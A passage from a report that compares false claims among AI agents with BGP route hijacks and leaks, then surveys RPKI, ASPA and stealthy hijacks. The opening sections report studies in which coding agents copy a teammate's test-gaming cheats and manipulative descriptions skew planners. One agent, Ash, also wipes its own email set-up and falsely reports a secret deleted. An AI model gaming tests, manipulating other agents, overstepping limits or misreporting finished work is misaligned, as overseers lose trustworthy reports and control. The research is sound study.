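| Avoiding the web worker | 37.25% | 84.31% | The web worker's share of plans rose from 3.77% to 56.60% |
| Exhaustive effort | 66.67% | 82.35% | Needless work fell from 54.40% to 47.75% of subtasks |
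| None (original description) | 84.31% | 82.35% | Almost none |

When the descriptions were honest, one fewer task out of 51 succeeded, which could well be noise. Success recovered fully or almost fully under all three attacks, although under the third the plans still contained more needless work than the original 39.62%.

DescGuard does not check whether a worker can do what its description says. "Summarises indemnification clauses in commercial contracts" names a function and has clear bounds, so it would pass every step even if the worker usually got the clauses wrong. In Wang's tests of tool listings, a specification raised a tool's chances of being chosen about as much as a superlative did. DescGuard would delete the superlative but keep a false specification, so it defends against distorted plans more than against false claims of competence. Yu and colleagues suggest also testing workers,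 but point out that tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try.

They also did not test descriptions written to get past DescGuard. If the defence is public, a provider can run its own copy and revise its description until enough of the text survives, much as the attacker in *ToolTweak* did with neutral rewording.

### Claims of reliability that change other agents' answers

A false claim can also spread after planning, when agents read one another's work. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested whether what a model reads about another agent's reliability affects its answers. They gave three small open models messages and varied how the text described the source. In all three, a stated track record shifted the model's preferences between answers more than a professional title did. An invented record would presumably have had the same effect.

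Other agents often influenced an agent's answer before it had written any reasoning. Batra and colleagues tested this by interrupting agents that were about to change their answers and making them answer immediately. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the changes made after reading what other agents wrote had already happened by then, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. The explanation an agent then writes may therefore be a poor record of why it changed its answer.

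Stated confidence also seems to matter. In the two-model debates in *CRAwDAD* (2025), a model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent reported higher confidence. This is weaker evidence, because a confident opponent may also have had better arguments. The more confident model didn't always prevail, since debate corrected the first speaker in 577 cases where it had been more than 90% confident in a wrong answer.

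*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that made decisions after reading the opinions of five others. In one test, three of the five argued for a wrong answer and stressed their own experience and expertise. When the deciding agent was the small model Qwen2.5 7B, this did no more harm than three agents arguing neutrally for a wrong answer. When it was the larger Qwen2.5 14B, stressing expertise lowered accuracy further on difficult exam questions in every subject group. On a test of social bias, it lowered the larger model's accuracy only when the text left the answer open. These models are old, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a more capable agent will be less swayed by claims of expertise.

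An agent can also gain trust by citing someone else's authority. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give more weight to beliefs attributed to human experts than to those attributed to other models, and that the attribution can influence them more than the content. A provider might therefore gain more by claiming that experts had approved its answer than by praising itself.

### Cheating that spreads

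Other experiments show that agents copy what they see, and a false result can spread in the same way. No agent in these experiments makes a capability claim.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid told them not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. In the main experiments, which all used gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

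When Vaid added a one-line label saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to get past the test, so removing it from the record may be safer than labelling it, though Vaid has not tested this.

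Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Passing on a short summary instead of the whole conversation may therefore limit the spread.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues got a different ranking with other Claude and OpenAI models. They showed coders three to ten submissions from a cheating agent that the test software had passed. With the more infectious of two cheating agents, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the method in 52% to 85% of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it saw the test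 results, it cheated in 14.5% of cases after three examples and 24.9% after ten, so testing only first attempts would have shown almost no cheating.

Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for when cheating grows as agents learn from one another's work. Suppose each agent reads *k* earlier submissions, and a small share *x* of all passing submissions are cheats. The chance of seeing one cheat is then about *kx*. If an agent that sees one cheat copies it with probability *θ*, it produces a new cheat with probability *kxθ*. It passes the test honestly with probability *u*. The share of cheats among the next passing submissions is therefore roughly *kxθ*/*u*, so it changes at each step by a factor of

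*R* = *kθ*/*u*.

Cheating spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With invented values of *k* = 5 and *θ* = 0.1, *R* is 0.63 on easy tasks that agents solve 80% of the time, and 1.67 on hard tasks that they solve 30% of the time. *R* is higher on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. In the experiments, cheating mostly faded over the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks it sometimes persisted or grew after the original cheating agent had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the comments that justified one of the cheats also became more common and more persuasive along the chain.

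The same bad method can also spread through advice. When a cheating model wrote plans instead of programs, every coding model tested sometimes followed them, although Claude Opus 5 did so for at most 3% of problems. Separate models that reviewed the code blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the test software had reported a pass.

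### Work reported as done

An agent may also falsely report success after a task. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes this happening in a two-week trial in February 2026, in which twenty researchers tried to make agents fail. The agents had their own email accounts, chat access and control of a computer.

One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After some discussion, it wiped its own email set-up, losing its access to email, and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

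Ash also posted its version of events on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A day later, the researchers learned that another agent had put Ash on a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". That agent probably relied on Ash's post, and if so, it repeated the false report that the deletion had succeeded in its accusation against Ash.

In another case, a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file. Ash started two background programs and announced that the set-up was complete. This was true in a narrow sense, but it left out that the programs would run forever, which the owner would have wanted to know.

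Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and let untrusted people talk to the agents, against the agent software's advice, so the cases don't measure how often such reports are false. The reports are still a kind of capability claim, because "done" implies "I was able to do it". A2A's "completed" state is also self-reported, so it can be false in the same way, and the next agent in the workflow may start work based on it.

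### Honest agents and network shape

In Ko and colleagues' experiment, most deciding agents withstood one or two wrong opinions out of five, but their accuracy fell sharply once three were wrong. With all five wrong, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%. An attacker who can register several agents under different names could easily create such a majority.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports, more hopefully, that language models in networks of seven agents often kept their consensus when more than a third of the agents were malicious. A third is the classical limit for conventional systems. On school-level maths problems, the models kept their consensus in most network shapes even with six malicious agents. Such problems are easy to check, so an honest agent has less need to trust the others, which may explain part of the difference.

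Adding agents doesn't reliably help even when none of them is malicious. Pitre and colleagues found no significant drop in failures when they increased groups from three to seven agents, and the larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Batra and colleagues found that agents unanimously gave a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debating than after reconsidering alone. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak confirmation of any one agent's claim.

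Warnings from honest agents may matter more than the number of honest agents. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheat and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. By the end of the first problem, the share of agents that cheated reached 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. In small teams with one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

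The shape of the network had a less certain effect. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), an older study with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, found larger gaps. Faulty agents lowered performance by 5.5 points in a hierarchy, 10.5 in a flat group and 23.7 in a chain. The study attributes the hierarchy's advantage to an agent at the top that compares several answers to the same subtask.

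That advantage depends on the top agent getting accurate information. The planner in Yu and colleagues' system was also at the top of a hierarchy, and one misleading description spoiled the work of every agent below it. A hierarchy may therefore limit the damage from a worker's wrong answers but still spread a false description widely, because every worker follows the plan of the one agent that read it.

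## Internet routing accidents caused by one false announcement

One false announcement can misdirect traffic from thousands of networks, even though the Internet has no central planner to mislead, because networks pass the announcement on to one another. Operators call it a *hijack* when a network announces addresses or paths it has no right to, and a *route leak* when it passes on a real route to networks that should not receive it. Neither term implies intent. Several of the best-documented cases, the earliest of which predates BGP, began with a faulty machine or a missing filter.

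### A memory fault at Harvard

The ARPANET, the US research network from which the Internet developed, ran on minicomputers called Interface Message Processors (IMPs). Each IMP regularly sent its neighbours its estimated delays to every destination, and the neighbours used these estimates to choose routes. *Software Checksumming in the IMP and Network Reliability* (McQuillan, 1973) is an account from BBN, which ran the network.

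In 1971, the IMP at Harvard developed a memory fault and sent some routing messages that contained only zeros. Its neighbours read them as a delay of zero to every destination, which made Harvard "the best route to everywhere". Once this information had spread to the other IMPs, the whole network was "in a shambles".

The engineers responded by adding a checksum, a number that the sending IMP computes from the message and the receiving IMP computes again. If the two differ, the message was damaged on the way. But in 1973 another IMP brought down the whole network with false messages that had correct checksums. One broken instruction in the program that built the messages had filled them with random data before the IMP computed the checksum. The network did no useful work until the operators halted that IMP.

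After that, the program computed each checksum from the values it was supposed to write, and every IMP checked its own routing code before running it. These checks could catch a broken machine, but not a mistake in the formula of an undamaged program.

### AS7007

At about 11:30 a.m. on 25 April 1997, a customer of the American provider MAI sent one of MAI's routers about 23,000 routes, a large part of the Internet's routing table at the time. MAI had no filter on what this customer could send, as Bono (1997), who ran MAI's network, admits in *7007 Explanation and Apology*. The router, which used the number AS7007, then split the routes into more than 73,000 smaller ones and deleted their AS paths. It announced the result to Sprint, a large carrier, as if MAI held all those addresses.

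Other networks preferred these routes because they were more specific than the real ones, and the missing paths also made them look short. Freedman (1997), writing that afternoon at another provider, reports in *7007* that they displaced routes inside one customer's network. Three of the largest carriers, Sprint, UUNET and MCI, spread them. One Sprint router took in 72,000 routes before it "melted", as Freedman put it.

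MAI cut its connection to Sprint at 11:45, restarted the router at noon and unplugged all its equipment at 12:15. Ten minutes later, Sprint called to say that it could still see the routes, even though the router that had announced them had no power. At 2:14 p.m. Sprint still couldn't clear them from its tables, and some remained on the west coast until about 7 p.m. Freedman's engineers had the same trouble, because whenever they cleared the routes, new copies arrived from the big carriers.

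Some safeguards made things worse. Network routers could temporarily suppress, or "dampen", routes that changed too often. Freedman noted that when a router had suppressed all the specific routes to a destination, it did not fall back on a more general one, so some addresses became unreachable even though a good route existed.

MAI did not know why its router had altered the routes, but it suspected a bug in the manufacturer's software. Bono wasn't sure he could have repeated the event if he had tried.

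### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube

In February 2008, the government of Pakistan ordered the country's Internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom could have blocked YouTube's addresses with an access list. According to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), a commentary dated 24 February, it instead set up its own machines at those addresses. Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski (2008), in *The Day the YouTube Died*, thought it had simply discarded the traffic. Both methods need a route inside Pakistan Telecom's network. At 18:47 UTC on 24 February, the company also announced that route, for 208.65.153.0/24, to its provider PCCW Global.

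YouTube was announcing only the larger block 208.65.152.0/22, so the false route was more specific, and routers that received it preferred it. PCCW passed it on. In Brown and colleagues' data, 9 networks carried it at 18:48:00, 47 at 18:48:30, and 97 by 18:49:30, when it stopped spreading. Most of the Internet then sent its YouTube traffic to Pakistan and got nothing back.

YouTube needed 80 minutes to respond. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a reconstruction by the European address registry, and Brown and colleagues' timeline together show how the recovery went:

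| Time (UTC) | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | About 40 providers drop the false route within roughly a minute |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two halves of the /24 | About 25 more providers switch to YouTube |
| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom's number appears twice in the false path | The longer path loses to YouTube's in more networks |
| About 21:00 | PCCW withdraws the false route | The hijack ends |

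The two /25 halves would have overridden the false route everywhere, but few networks accept such small blocks. They reached only 21 of the networks that supply RIPE NCC with routes, while the /24 reached 105. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, adds that only networks that exchanged traffic directly with YouTube, and none of its paid providers, seemed to have accepted its corrective /24. If so, filters meant to stop false announcements also slowed YouTube's correction.

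The head of Pakistan's telecommunications regulator told reporters that a "malfunction" elsewhere had probably caused YouTube's wider problems. He may well have believed it, since the order was to block the site only in Pakistan.

### The leak that Verizon passed on

DQE Communications, a provider in Pennsylvania, used a *BGP optimiser*, a program that splits prefixes into smaller ones so that a network can steer its own traffic more finely. One block it split was 104.20.0.0/20, which belonged to Cloudflare, a company that delivers other companies' websites. The two /21 halves should never have left DQE's network, but on 24 June 2019 DQE announced them to a customer, Allegheny Technologies. Allegheny passed them on to its other provider, Verizon, which announced them to the rest of the world.

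The leaked routes had long AS paths that correctly ended at Cloudflare, and routers chose them only because they were more specific. The leak disrupted Telecom Italia's traffic even though it had a direct connection to Cloudflare (Levy, 2019, *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*). It affected about 2,400 networks, and at its worst Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic. Packets could in principle have reached Cloudflare by this detour, but the networks along it didn't have the capacity for so many. An agent with a truthful card could fail in the same way if a router that always picks the best claim sent it everyone's tasks.

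The leak lasted just over two hours. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet*, published that day, reports that its engineers eventually reached someone by phone at DQE who could stop the announcements to Allegheny. Verizon had not replied eight hours after the leak. Cloudflare was a victim and openly angry, and it was guessing when it blamed Verizon's missing filters on "sloppiness or laziness". But Levy took the times and paths from a public archive, so anyone can check them.

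### When the traffic still arrives

A hijack can create a black hole, where traffic disappears, or an interception, where traffic takes a detour but still reaches its destination. CAIDA, a research group that measures the Internet, cites China Telecom's announcements of 8 April 2010 as proof that interception can happen on a large scale.

China Telecom announced false paths to about 50,000 prefixes, very few of which were more specific than the real ones. In *Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies*, Gill (2012) counted 44 networks that switched to these paths. In 98% of cases, they switched because China Telecom's path was shorter. The Australian academic network alone switched for more than 32,000 prefixes.

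Hijacked traffic can reach its destination only if another neighbour of the hijacker ignores the false route. In one of Gill's examples, AT&T chose China Telecom's path because it had three steps instead of four. Level 3, another large carrier, kept its own path through Verizon because Verizon was a paying customer. China Telecom could therefore pass AT&T's traffic to Level 3, which delivered it. Users would have noticed at most a delay.

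The episode lasted about 18 minutes, and people still dispute whether it was intentional. IEEE Spectrum's *China Telecom Denies It Hijacked the Internet* (2010) reports that China Telecom denied a hijack and that a US congressional commission wrote that the evidence "does not clearly indicate whether it was perpetrated intentionally". Gill found that American prefixes made up a smaller share of hijacked prefixes than of all prefixes, which fits an accident better than an attack on the United States. But an attacker could hide a few targets among thousands of other prefixes, and Gill stresses that routing data can't prove intent.

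Interception has a close counterpart in agent delegation, where it may be easier. A provider agent could read a client's contract, pass the task to an honest provider in the same registry and return a good summary. It wouldn't need a neighbour that ignores its false claim, as an intercepting network does. Encryption also hides the content of much Internet traffic from the networks that carry it, but an agent has to read a contract to summarise it. The closest equivalent of a black hole is an agent that never answers, which a client will notice.

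### Narrow claims and repeated claims

AS7007, Pakistan Telecom and the 2019 leak all drew traffic because Internet routers prefer more specific routes. Agent routers only partly share this preference. In the tests on tool listings, a specific claim sometimes won, but LevelBlue's broad rogue card beat a more specific one.

The optimiser also suggests a trick that was not tested in those experiments. A provider could split one general card into dozens of narrow ones, each looking like a specialist's. Honest providers could respond in kind, much as YouTube did, but the registry would then fill up. Brown and colleagues estimated that if every network protected itself by announcing all its addresses as /24 blocks, the global routing table would grow to around 10 million entries, far more than routers in 2008 could hold.

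PCCW and Verizon each turned a local mistake into a global one by passing it on to other networks, whereas most agent routers read a card and assign the task without telling other routers about the card. A false card spreads mainly through the registry, which shows it to every client that searches. The registry's operator can delete the card in one place, which nobody could do for AS7007's routes. But if the operator misses the card, there may be no intermediate network to stop it.

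Subcontracting is closer to a route leak. A provider agent may pass work to a second agent and list that agent's skills on its own card, so the client relies on a secondhand claim. In BGP, the AS path normally names every network on the route, which let some networks recognise the 2019 leak. The standard agent card has no field for subcontractors.

A false route usually diverts traffic without making the network switch endlessly between routes. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2012) point out in *Network-Destabilizing Attacks* that in almost every known case, the faulty router kept repeating the same false information. They show that the Internet's commercial routing policies prevent such constant claims from causing lasting instability. Agent systems have no comparable policies, and a provider can keep rewriting its card, as the attacking model in *ToolTweak* did.

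### Copies that outlive the correction

A BGP route has no expiry date, so a router keeps it until the neighbour that sent it withdraws it or their connection ends. If a withdrawal gets lost, the route stays, and operators call it a zombie. Cloudflare's *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting* (2025) lists buggy software and slow processing as possible causes.

Xygkou, Chariton and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look into Long-lived BGP Zombies*, measured how often withdrawn routes stay in routers' tables. They announced 96 unused prefixes a day, withdrew each after 15 minutes, and checked the tables of several hundred routers for any that remained. After 90 minutes, 6.6% of the announcements were still in at least one table, and after three hours about 2% were. These figures exclude three routers that kept unusually many old routes.

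One route persisted, on and off, for eight and a half months. It had vanished from every table by 21 June 2024, but reappeared in one a week later. It disappeared again in October, then came back from late November until March. This may have happened because a router that still holds an old route announces it again after a connection resets. In that case, repairing one machine is not enough. A similar problem occurred in the 1980 ARPANET crash. Rosen reports in *RFC 789* that when engineers restarted individual IMPs (the network's routers), the machines worked well until they rejoined the network, and then failed like the rest.

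Old routes are especially harmful when they are specific. If a company withdraws a small prefix and sells the larger block that contains it, any network that still has the old route will keep sending traffic for the small prefix towards the seller, even after the buyer announces the whole block.

Agent cards can also go stale, though probably not for as long. The A2A documentation on *Agent Discovery* recommends that servers set how long clients and intermediaries may keep a copy of a card. One client library, *a2a-rust 0.1.0*, reuses a copy for up to 300 seconds by default, so it could keep using a false card for up to five minutes after the card is corrected. A dishonest provider could set a much longer period for clients that follow the server's setting. Details that a developer has typed into a configuration file, or that an agent has saved in its notes, may have no expiry date.

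### What accident reports leave out

These accidents became famous because they were large or broke popular services. Brown and colleagues looked for less visible ones in address blocks that the US Defense Department owned but did not use, where any announcement had to be a hijack even if no one complained. They listed seven hijacks from the first five months of 2008. These lasted from about two minutes to three and a half weeks and did the department no harm. The list is only a sample, but it suggests that many false announcements are never written up.

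Even careful monitoring misses a lot. *Hunting stuck routes with the BGP Clock* (Chariton, 2026) reports evidence of stuck routes hundreds of times a day, from direct observation of only about 1% of networks. Records of routes also don't show how much traffic used them. After the China Telecom incident, a claim spread that 15% of Internet traffic had gone through China. According to IT World Canada, Craig Labovitz of the monitoring company Arbor Networks thought the figure came from the number of affected routes, about 40,000 out of 340,000. Arbor measured a traffic increase of at most a few gigabits per second, out of a total of at least 80,000 gigabits per second. eWeek quotes Labovitz as finding no "statistically significant increase" in traffic to China that day.

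Case reports also have no control group. They can show that a false announcement may spread worldwide within two minutes, but not what share of false announcements do so or how much a given safeguard lowers the risk. They are even weaker evidence of how often agents would fail in a similar way.

The 2019 leak comes closest to a comparison, because the same routes reached networks with different defences. Telia, NTT and AT&T did not pass them on. All three reject a route from one of the largest carriers if another of these carriers appears further along its path, since these carriers all connect to each other directly. Cloudflare's traffic stayed normal with AT&T but not with Verizon or Telecom Italia. But the networks chose their own defences and may have differed in other ways. AT&T also rejected routes that contradicted the address holders' signed records, so its normal traffic doesn't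 show which of the two defences was needed.

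## Signed routes and the hijacks that passed the checks

The signed records that AT&T used in 2019 come from the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The regional registry that assigns a prefix certifies its holder, and the holder signs a statement saying which autonomous system may announce the prefix. Other networks download these statements and compare them with the announcements they receive, which is called *origin validation*. This checks the network where a route ends but not the path to it.

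Two further safeguards deal with the path. Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) checks whether the links between networks are plausible, and BGPsec has each network sign its own hop.

### One announcement, three verdicts

The holder's signed statement is a *route origin authorisation*. It contains a prefix, one AS number and, optionally, a maximum length, which limits how specific an announcement can be. An announcement is *valid* if its origin and length match at least one authorisation. It is *invalid* if authorisations cover the addresses but none of them matches, and *not found* if no authorisation covers the addresses. Networks that enforce the check normally discard invalid routes and accept the rest. Rejecting "not found" routes would cut them off from everyone who hasn't signed an authorisation.

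In the earlier example, a hospital, AS 64500, holds 198.18.0.0/22, and a company abroad, AS 64510, announces 198.18.2.0/24. While the hospital has signed nothing, the company's announcement is classed as "not found", and networks accept it. The hospital then signs an authorisation for its /22 and leaves the maximum length blank, which has the same effect as setting it to 22. The company's announcement is now "invalid", because it has the wrong origin and is too specific.

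The company could try again with a forged path that ends in the hospital's number and has the company's own number just before it, as if the company were the hospital's Internet provider. The origin now matches, so only the length can expose the forgery. If the hospital has set a maximum length of 24, perhaps so that it can announce smaller blocks later, the forged /24 is valid.

| Announcement | Nothing signed | Maximum length 22 | Maximum length 24 |
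|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own /22 | Not found | Valid | Valid |
| Hospital's own /24, to win back traffic | Not found | Invalid | Valid |
| Company's /24, with its own number as origin | Not found | Invalid | Invalid |
| Company's /24, with the hospital's number as origin | Not found | Invalid | Valid |
| Company's /22, with the hospital's number as origin | Not found | Valid | Valid |

A strict maximum length also prevents the hospital from countering a hijack with more specific routes of its own until it signs a new authorisation. YouTube used this defence in 2008, when it announced the same /24 as Pakistan Telecom. No maximum length stops the company from announcing the whole /22 with a forged origin, but that route is only as specific as the hospital's, so it attracts only some of the traffic.

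### Checking links and signing hops

ASPA can catch the forged path. The hospital signs a list of its providers, which here contains only AS 64501. A network that receives a route through AS 64510 can check the list, see that AS 64510 isn't on it and reject the route.

The same lists expose route leaks. APNIC (2026), the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, gives an example like the 2019 leak, in which Allegheny passed a route from one of its providers, DQE, to another, Verizon. If DQE had signed a list of its providers, Verizon could have seen that Allegheny was not on it. Networks further along the path could also have checked the list, even if Verizon had not.

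A forger can try to evade ASPA by inserting one of the hospital's real providers into the path. APNIC points out that this works only if the inserted provider has not signed its own list, and that it makes the path longer, so routers are less likely to choose it. But path length doesn't matter when the forged prefix is more specific than the real one, so ASPA works best with strict maximum prefix lengths.

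Under BGPsec, a stricter standard from 2017, each network signs the path so far, together with the number of the neighbour that will receive it next. The company could not forge a link to the hospital, because it would need the hospital's signature on an announcement addressed to AS 64510. But the chain of signatures breaks at the first network that doesn't take part, and hardly any networks take part. BGPsec also doesn't stop leaks, because each network in a leaked path did receive the route from the one before it. Nor does it control where packets go. In the example by Goldberg and colleagues, a network announced one genuine path and sent the traffic along another.

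### How many networks sign and how many check

Many more networks sign authorisations than check them. Authorisations covered 57.1% of IPv4 prefixes in March 2025, according to *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* (Snijders, 2026) reports 344,209 authorisations at the end of 2025, 23% more than a year earlier. The number of IPv4 addresses they covered grew by 10%.

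Estimates of how many networks enforce origin validation range from several hundred to more than three thousand. Three thousand is about 4% of the roughly 77,600 networks, but those enforcing it include backbone carriers, whose decisions affect many others. APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) cites an analysis by the monitoring company Kentik, which found that judging a route invalid cuts its spread by half or more.

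That is a large effect for a voluntary measure. But a false route to a more specific prefix has no competing route in the networks that still accept it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such hijacks succeeded 40% of the time even when 60% of networks enforced the check.

Origin validation is most useful against accidents. Pakistan Telecom's false route had the wrong origin, so a correct authorisation would have made it invalid in every network that checked. The check helped in a similar case in June 2026, when Telegram was blocked in India, according to Madory's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (2026).

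ASPA is at a much earlier stage. Snijders counted 87 networks with signed provider lists at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later, and put the share at about 0.5% of all networks in January 2026. In February, alexband (2026), posting for the makers of the checking software Routinator, reported more than 1,000 lists. By July, three of the five regional registries let their members sign lists, and APNIC expected the other two to follow by the end of the year. APNIC also found that few networks were checking routes against the lists yet. The specification, *A Profile for Autonomous System Provider Authorization* (Snijders, Azimov and colleagues, 2026), was still a draft on 29 July.

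### When filtering hides a hijack

A network that enforces origin validation can still lose traffic to a hijacker, and the check may make the loss harder to notice. APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025) documents a February 2025 case in which AS17894 announced a /24 inside another network's /16, most likely by mistake. AS37100 rejected the /24 as invalid and kept its valid route for the /16.

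That valid route ran through AS6762, which did not check origins and had accepted the /24. AS37100 sent packets along it towards the rightful holder, but AS6762 diverted them. The /24 did not appear in AS37100's routing table, yet packets that the researchers traced from there ended up in AS17894.

Chen and colleagues call this a stealthy hijack. They found 1,393 possible incidents in two months of routing data from 2025, and other records supported 318 of them with high confidence. They also computed 8.3 billion routes across the whole Internet, using the best available data on which networks filter. They estimated that a stealthy hijack has a 14.1% chance of success overall, and up to a 99.5% chance for certain combinations of hijacker and target.

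Origin validation doesn't cause these diversions. AS37100 would have lost the same traffic without its filter, but the false route would have been in its table, where a monitor could find it. Stealthy hijacks depend on some networks filtering while others don't, so the risk first rises and then falls as filtering spreads. The researchers think the risk may now be starting to fall.

In a comment under APNIC's article, a reader suggested that AS37100 could have discarded all traffic to the false /24. Yihao Chen, one of the researchers, replied that this would prevent the diversion, but that operators generally consider it too aggressive and that attackers could abuse it to cause outages. An attacker could announce somebody else's addresses, and networks following this policy would then discard traffic to those addresses. The article recommends that networks instead monitor the invalid routes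 they reject and share summaries of them.

Something similar could happen in agent delegation when providers subcontract. A careful client may reject a dubious agent, then hire a reputable one that passes the task to the rejected one. The client's own records would show no sign of this.

### Authorisations that were too broad

In 2022, attackers diverted users of Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, to a malicious copy of its website. The real site used addresses belonging to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the attackers used a false route from a small hosting provider to divert traffic for a specific block of those addresses. They designed the route to pass both origin validation and checks against the Internet Routing Registry, an older set of databases in which networks record their routes.

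Madory attributes part of the problem to AWS's authorisations, which allowed several origins and any prefix size from a /10 to a /24. AWS has since restricted them to the routes it announces.

The hijack of Softaculous in August 2026 used the same weakness. Softaculous makes software for hosting companies, and its update server and customer website used addresses from Hetzner, a larger hosting company. Hetzner announced a /16, but its authorisation allowed anything down to a /24. On 28 August, a false route appeared for the /24 that contained Softaculous's servers. Its path ended in Hetzner's number, with the number of the provider NexonHost just before it. Madory thinks someone either broke into NexonHost or was a customer who exploited gaps in its security. The false route passed the validity check, and no other /24 competed with it.

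Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), the company's own account, reconstructs the spread from 368 networks that supply routing data to RIPE NCC. All 368 carried the false route at some point. When it was active, typically about 72% of them sent traffic to the attacker. But the route kept appearing and disappearing, so the average over the full 33 hours was 28%. Carriers helped lower that average by dampening the unstable route, which protected people here even though dampening had hindered the recovery from AS7007.

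The attacker also obtained a TLS certificate, a signed file that lets a browser or other program confirm that it has reached the real owner of a domain. The certificate authority, Let's Encrypt, automatically issues certificates to anyone who can show control of a domain. It tests for control from several places on the Internet, so that a local hijack isn't enough to pass. This hijack had spread so widely that the attacker controlled the answers to enough of the tests to get the certificate.

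As a result, visitors saw no warning. A small number of servers that checked for updates during the attack received a malicious one, and the update program did not verify packages cryptographically. The update relied on the certificate, which in turn relied on correct routing. If the program had required the package to be signed with a key the attacker didn't have, it could have rejected the malicious update regardless of the route the update took.

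Some services don't verify the other party at all. Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT* describes hijacks in November 2026 that redirected Bitcoin mining machines at more than a thousand sites to an imposter in the same second. The machines used an older protocol that has no way to check who is on the other end of the connection.

Hetzner stopped the first wave of the Softaculous hijack after about 12 hours by announcing the /24 itself. It later withdrew that route, and the hijack resumed within six hours. The vendor Everywan notes that the broad authorisation that let the forgery through also made Hetzner's correction valid. With a strict authorisation, Hetzner would have needed to sign a new one, which can take up to 30 minutes to spread, according to *Signed but not secure* (Cartwright-Cox, 2024). That delay seems small compared with the 12 hours Hetzner took to respond.

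Madory argues that a strict authorisation would have limited the hijack enough for Let's Encrypt to detect it, but he also warns against overselling origin validation as a defence against a determined attacker. Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* shows that the forged link to NexonHost would have been invalid if Hetzner had used ASPA to sign a list of its providers, though only networks that check such lists would have rejected the route.

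Broad authorisations used to be common. Everywan cites a June 2017 measurement that found 12% of authorised prefixes had a maximum length greater than the prefix's own length. Of those, 84% were open to this kind of forgery. Current advice is for operators to omit the maximum length in most cases.

### A customer with forged documents

In July 2025, a user reported that emails were not reaching their recipient. The cause was a hijack of addresses belonging to LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. False routes had appeared three times in four days, for about 20, 15 and 5 minutes.

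The investigation, which APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) also describes, led to the AS number of a small Internet provider in Indonesia that had nothing to do with the hijack. Someone had impersonated the provider with forged documents and a similar domain name, and persuaded a multinational carrier to connect a network under the provider's AS number. From that network, the attacker announced routes with several forged origins.

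The attacker did not have to defeat RPKI. LACNIC blames the spread on networks that don't enforce origin validation or that accept "not found" routes. It also blames broad maximum lengths, which made some of the more specific prefixes valid. LACNIC thinks ASPA would have made the attack far harder, because the real holders of the forged origin numbers could have listed their providers.

The carrier could also have stopped the attack before any route existed by using ordinary identity checks, which route signatures cannot replace. LACNIC advises carriers to check a new customer against registry records, call the contact registered there and check the age of the customer's domain. It also tells them to reject letters of authorisation, which are easy to forge.

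Forged numbers can also direct suspicion at innocent networks. The investigators at first suspected the Indonesian provider, and speakers at a later conference apologised to it. Cloudflare's *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs* describes a hijack whose path included Cloudflare's number next to that of a network it was not connected to. The traffic never passed through Cloudflare. A system that penalised every network named in a false path would have punished innocent networks in both cases, and agent registries that collect complaints could make the same mistake.

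### From false origins to false paths

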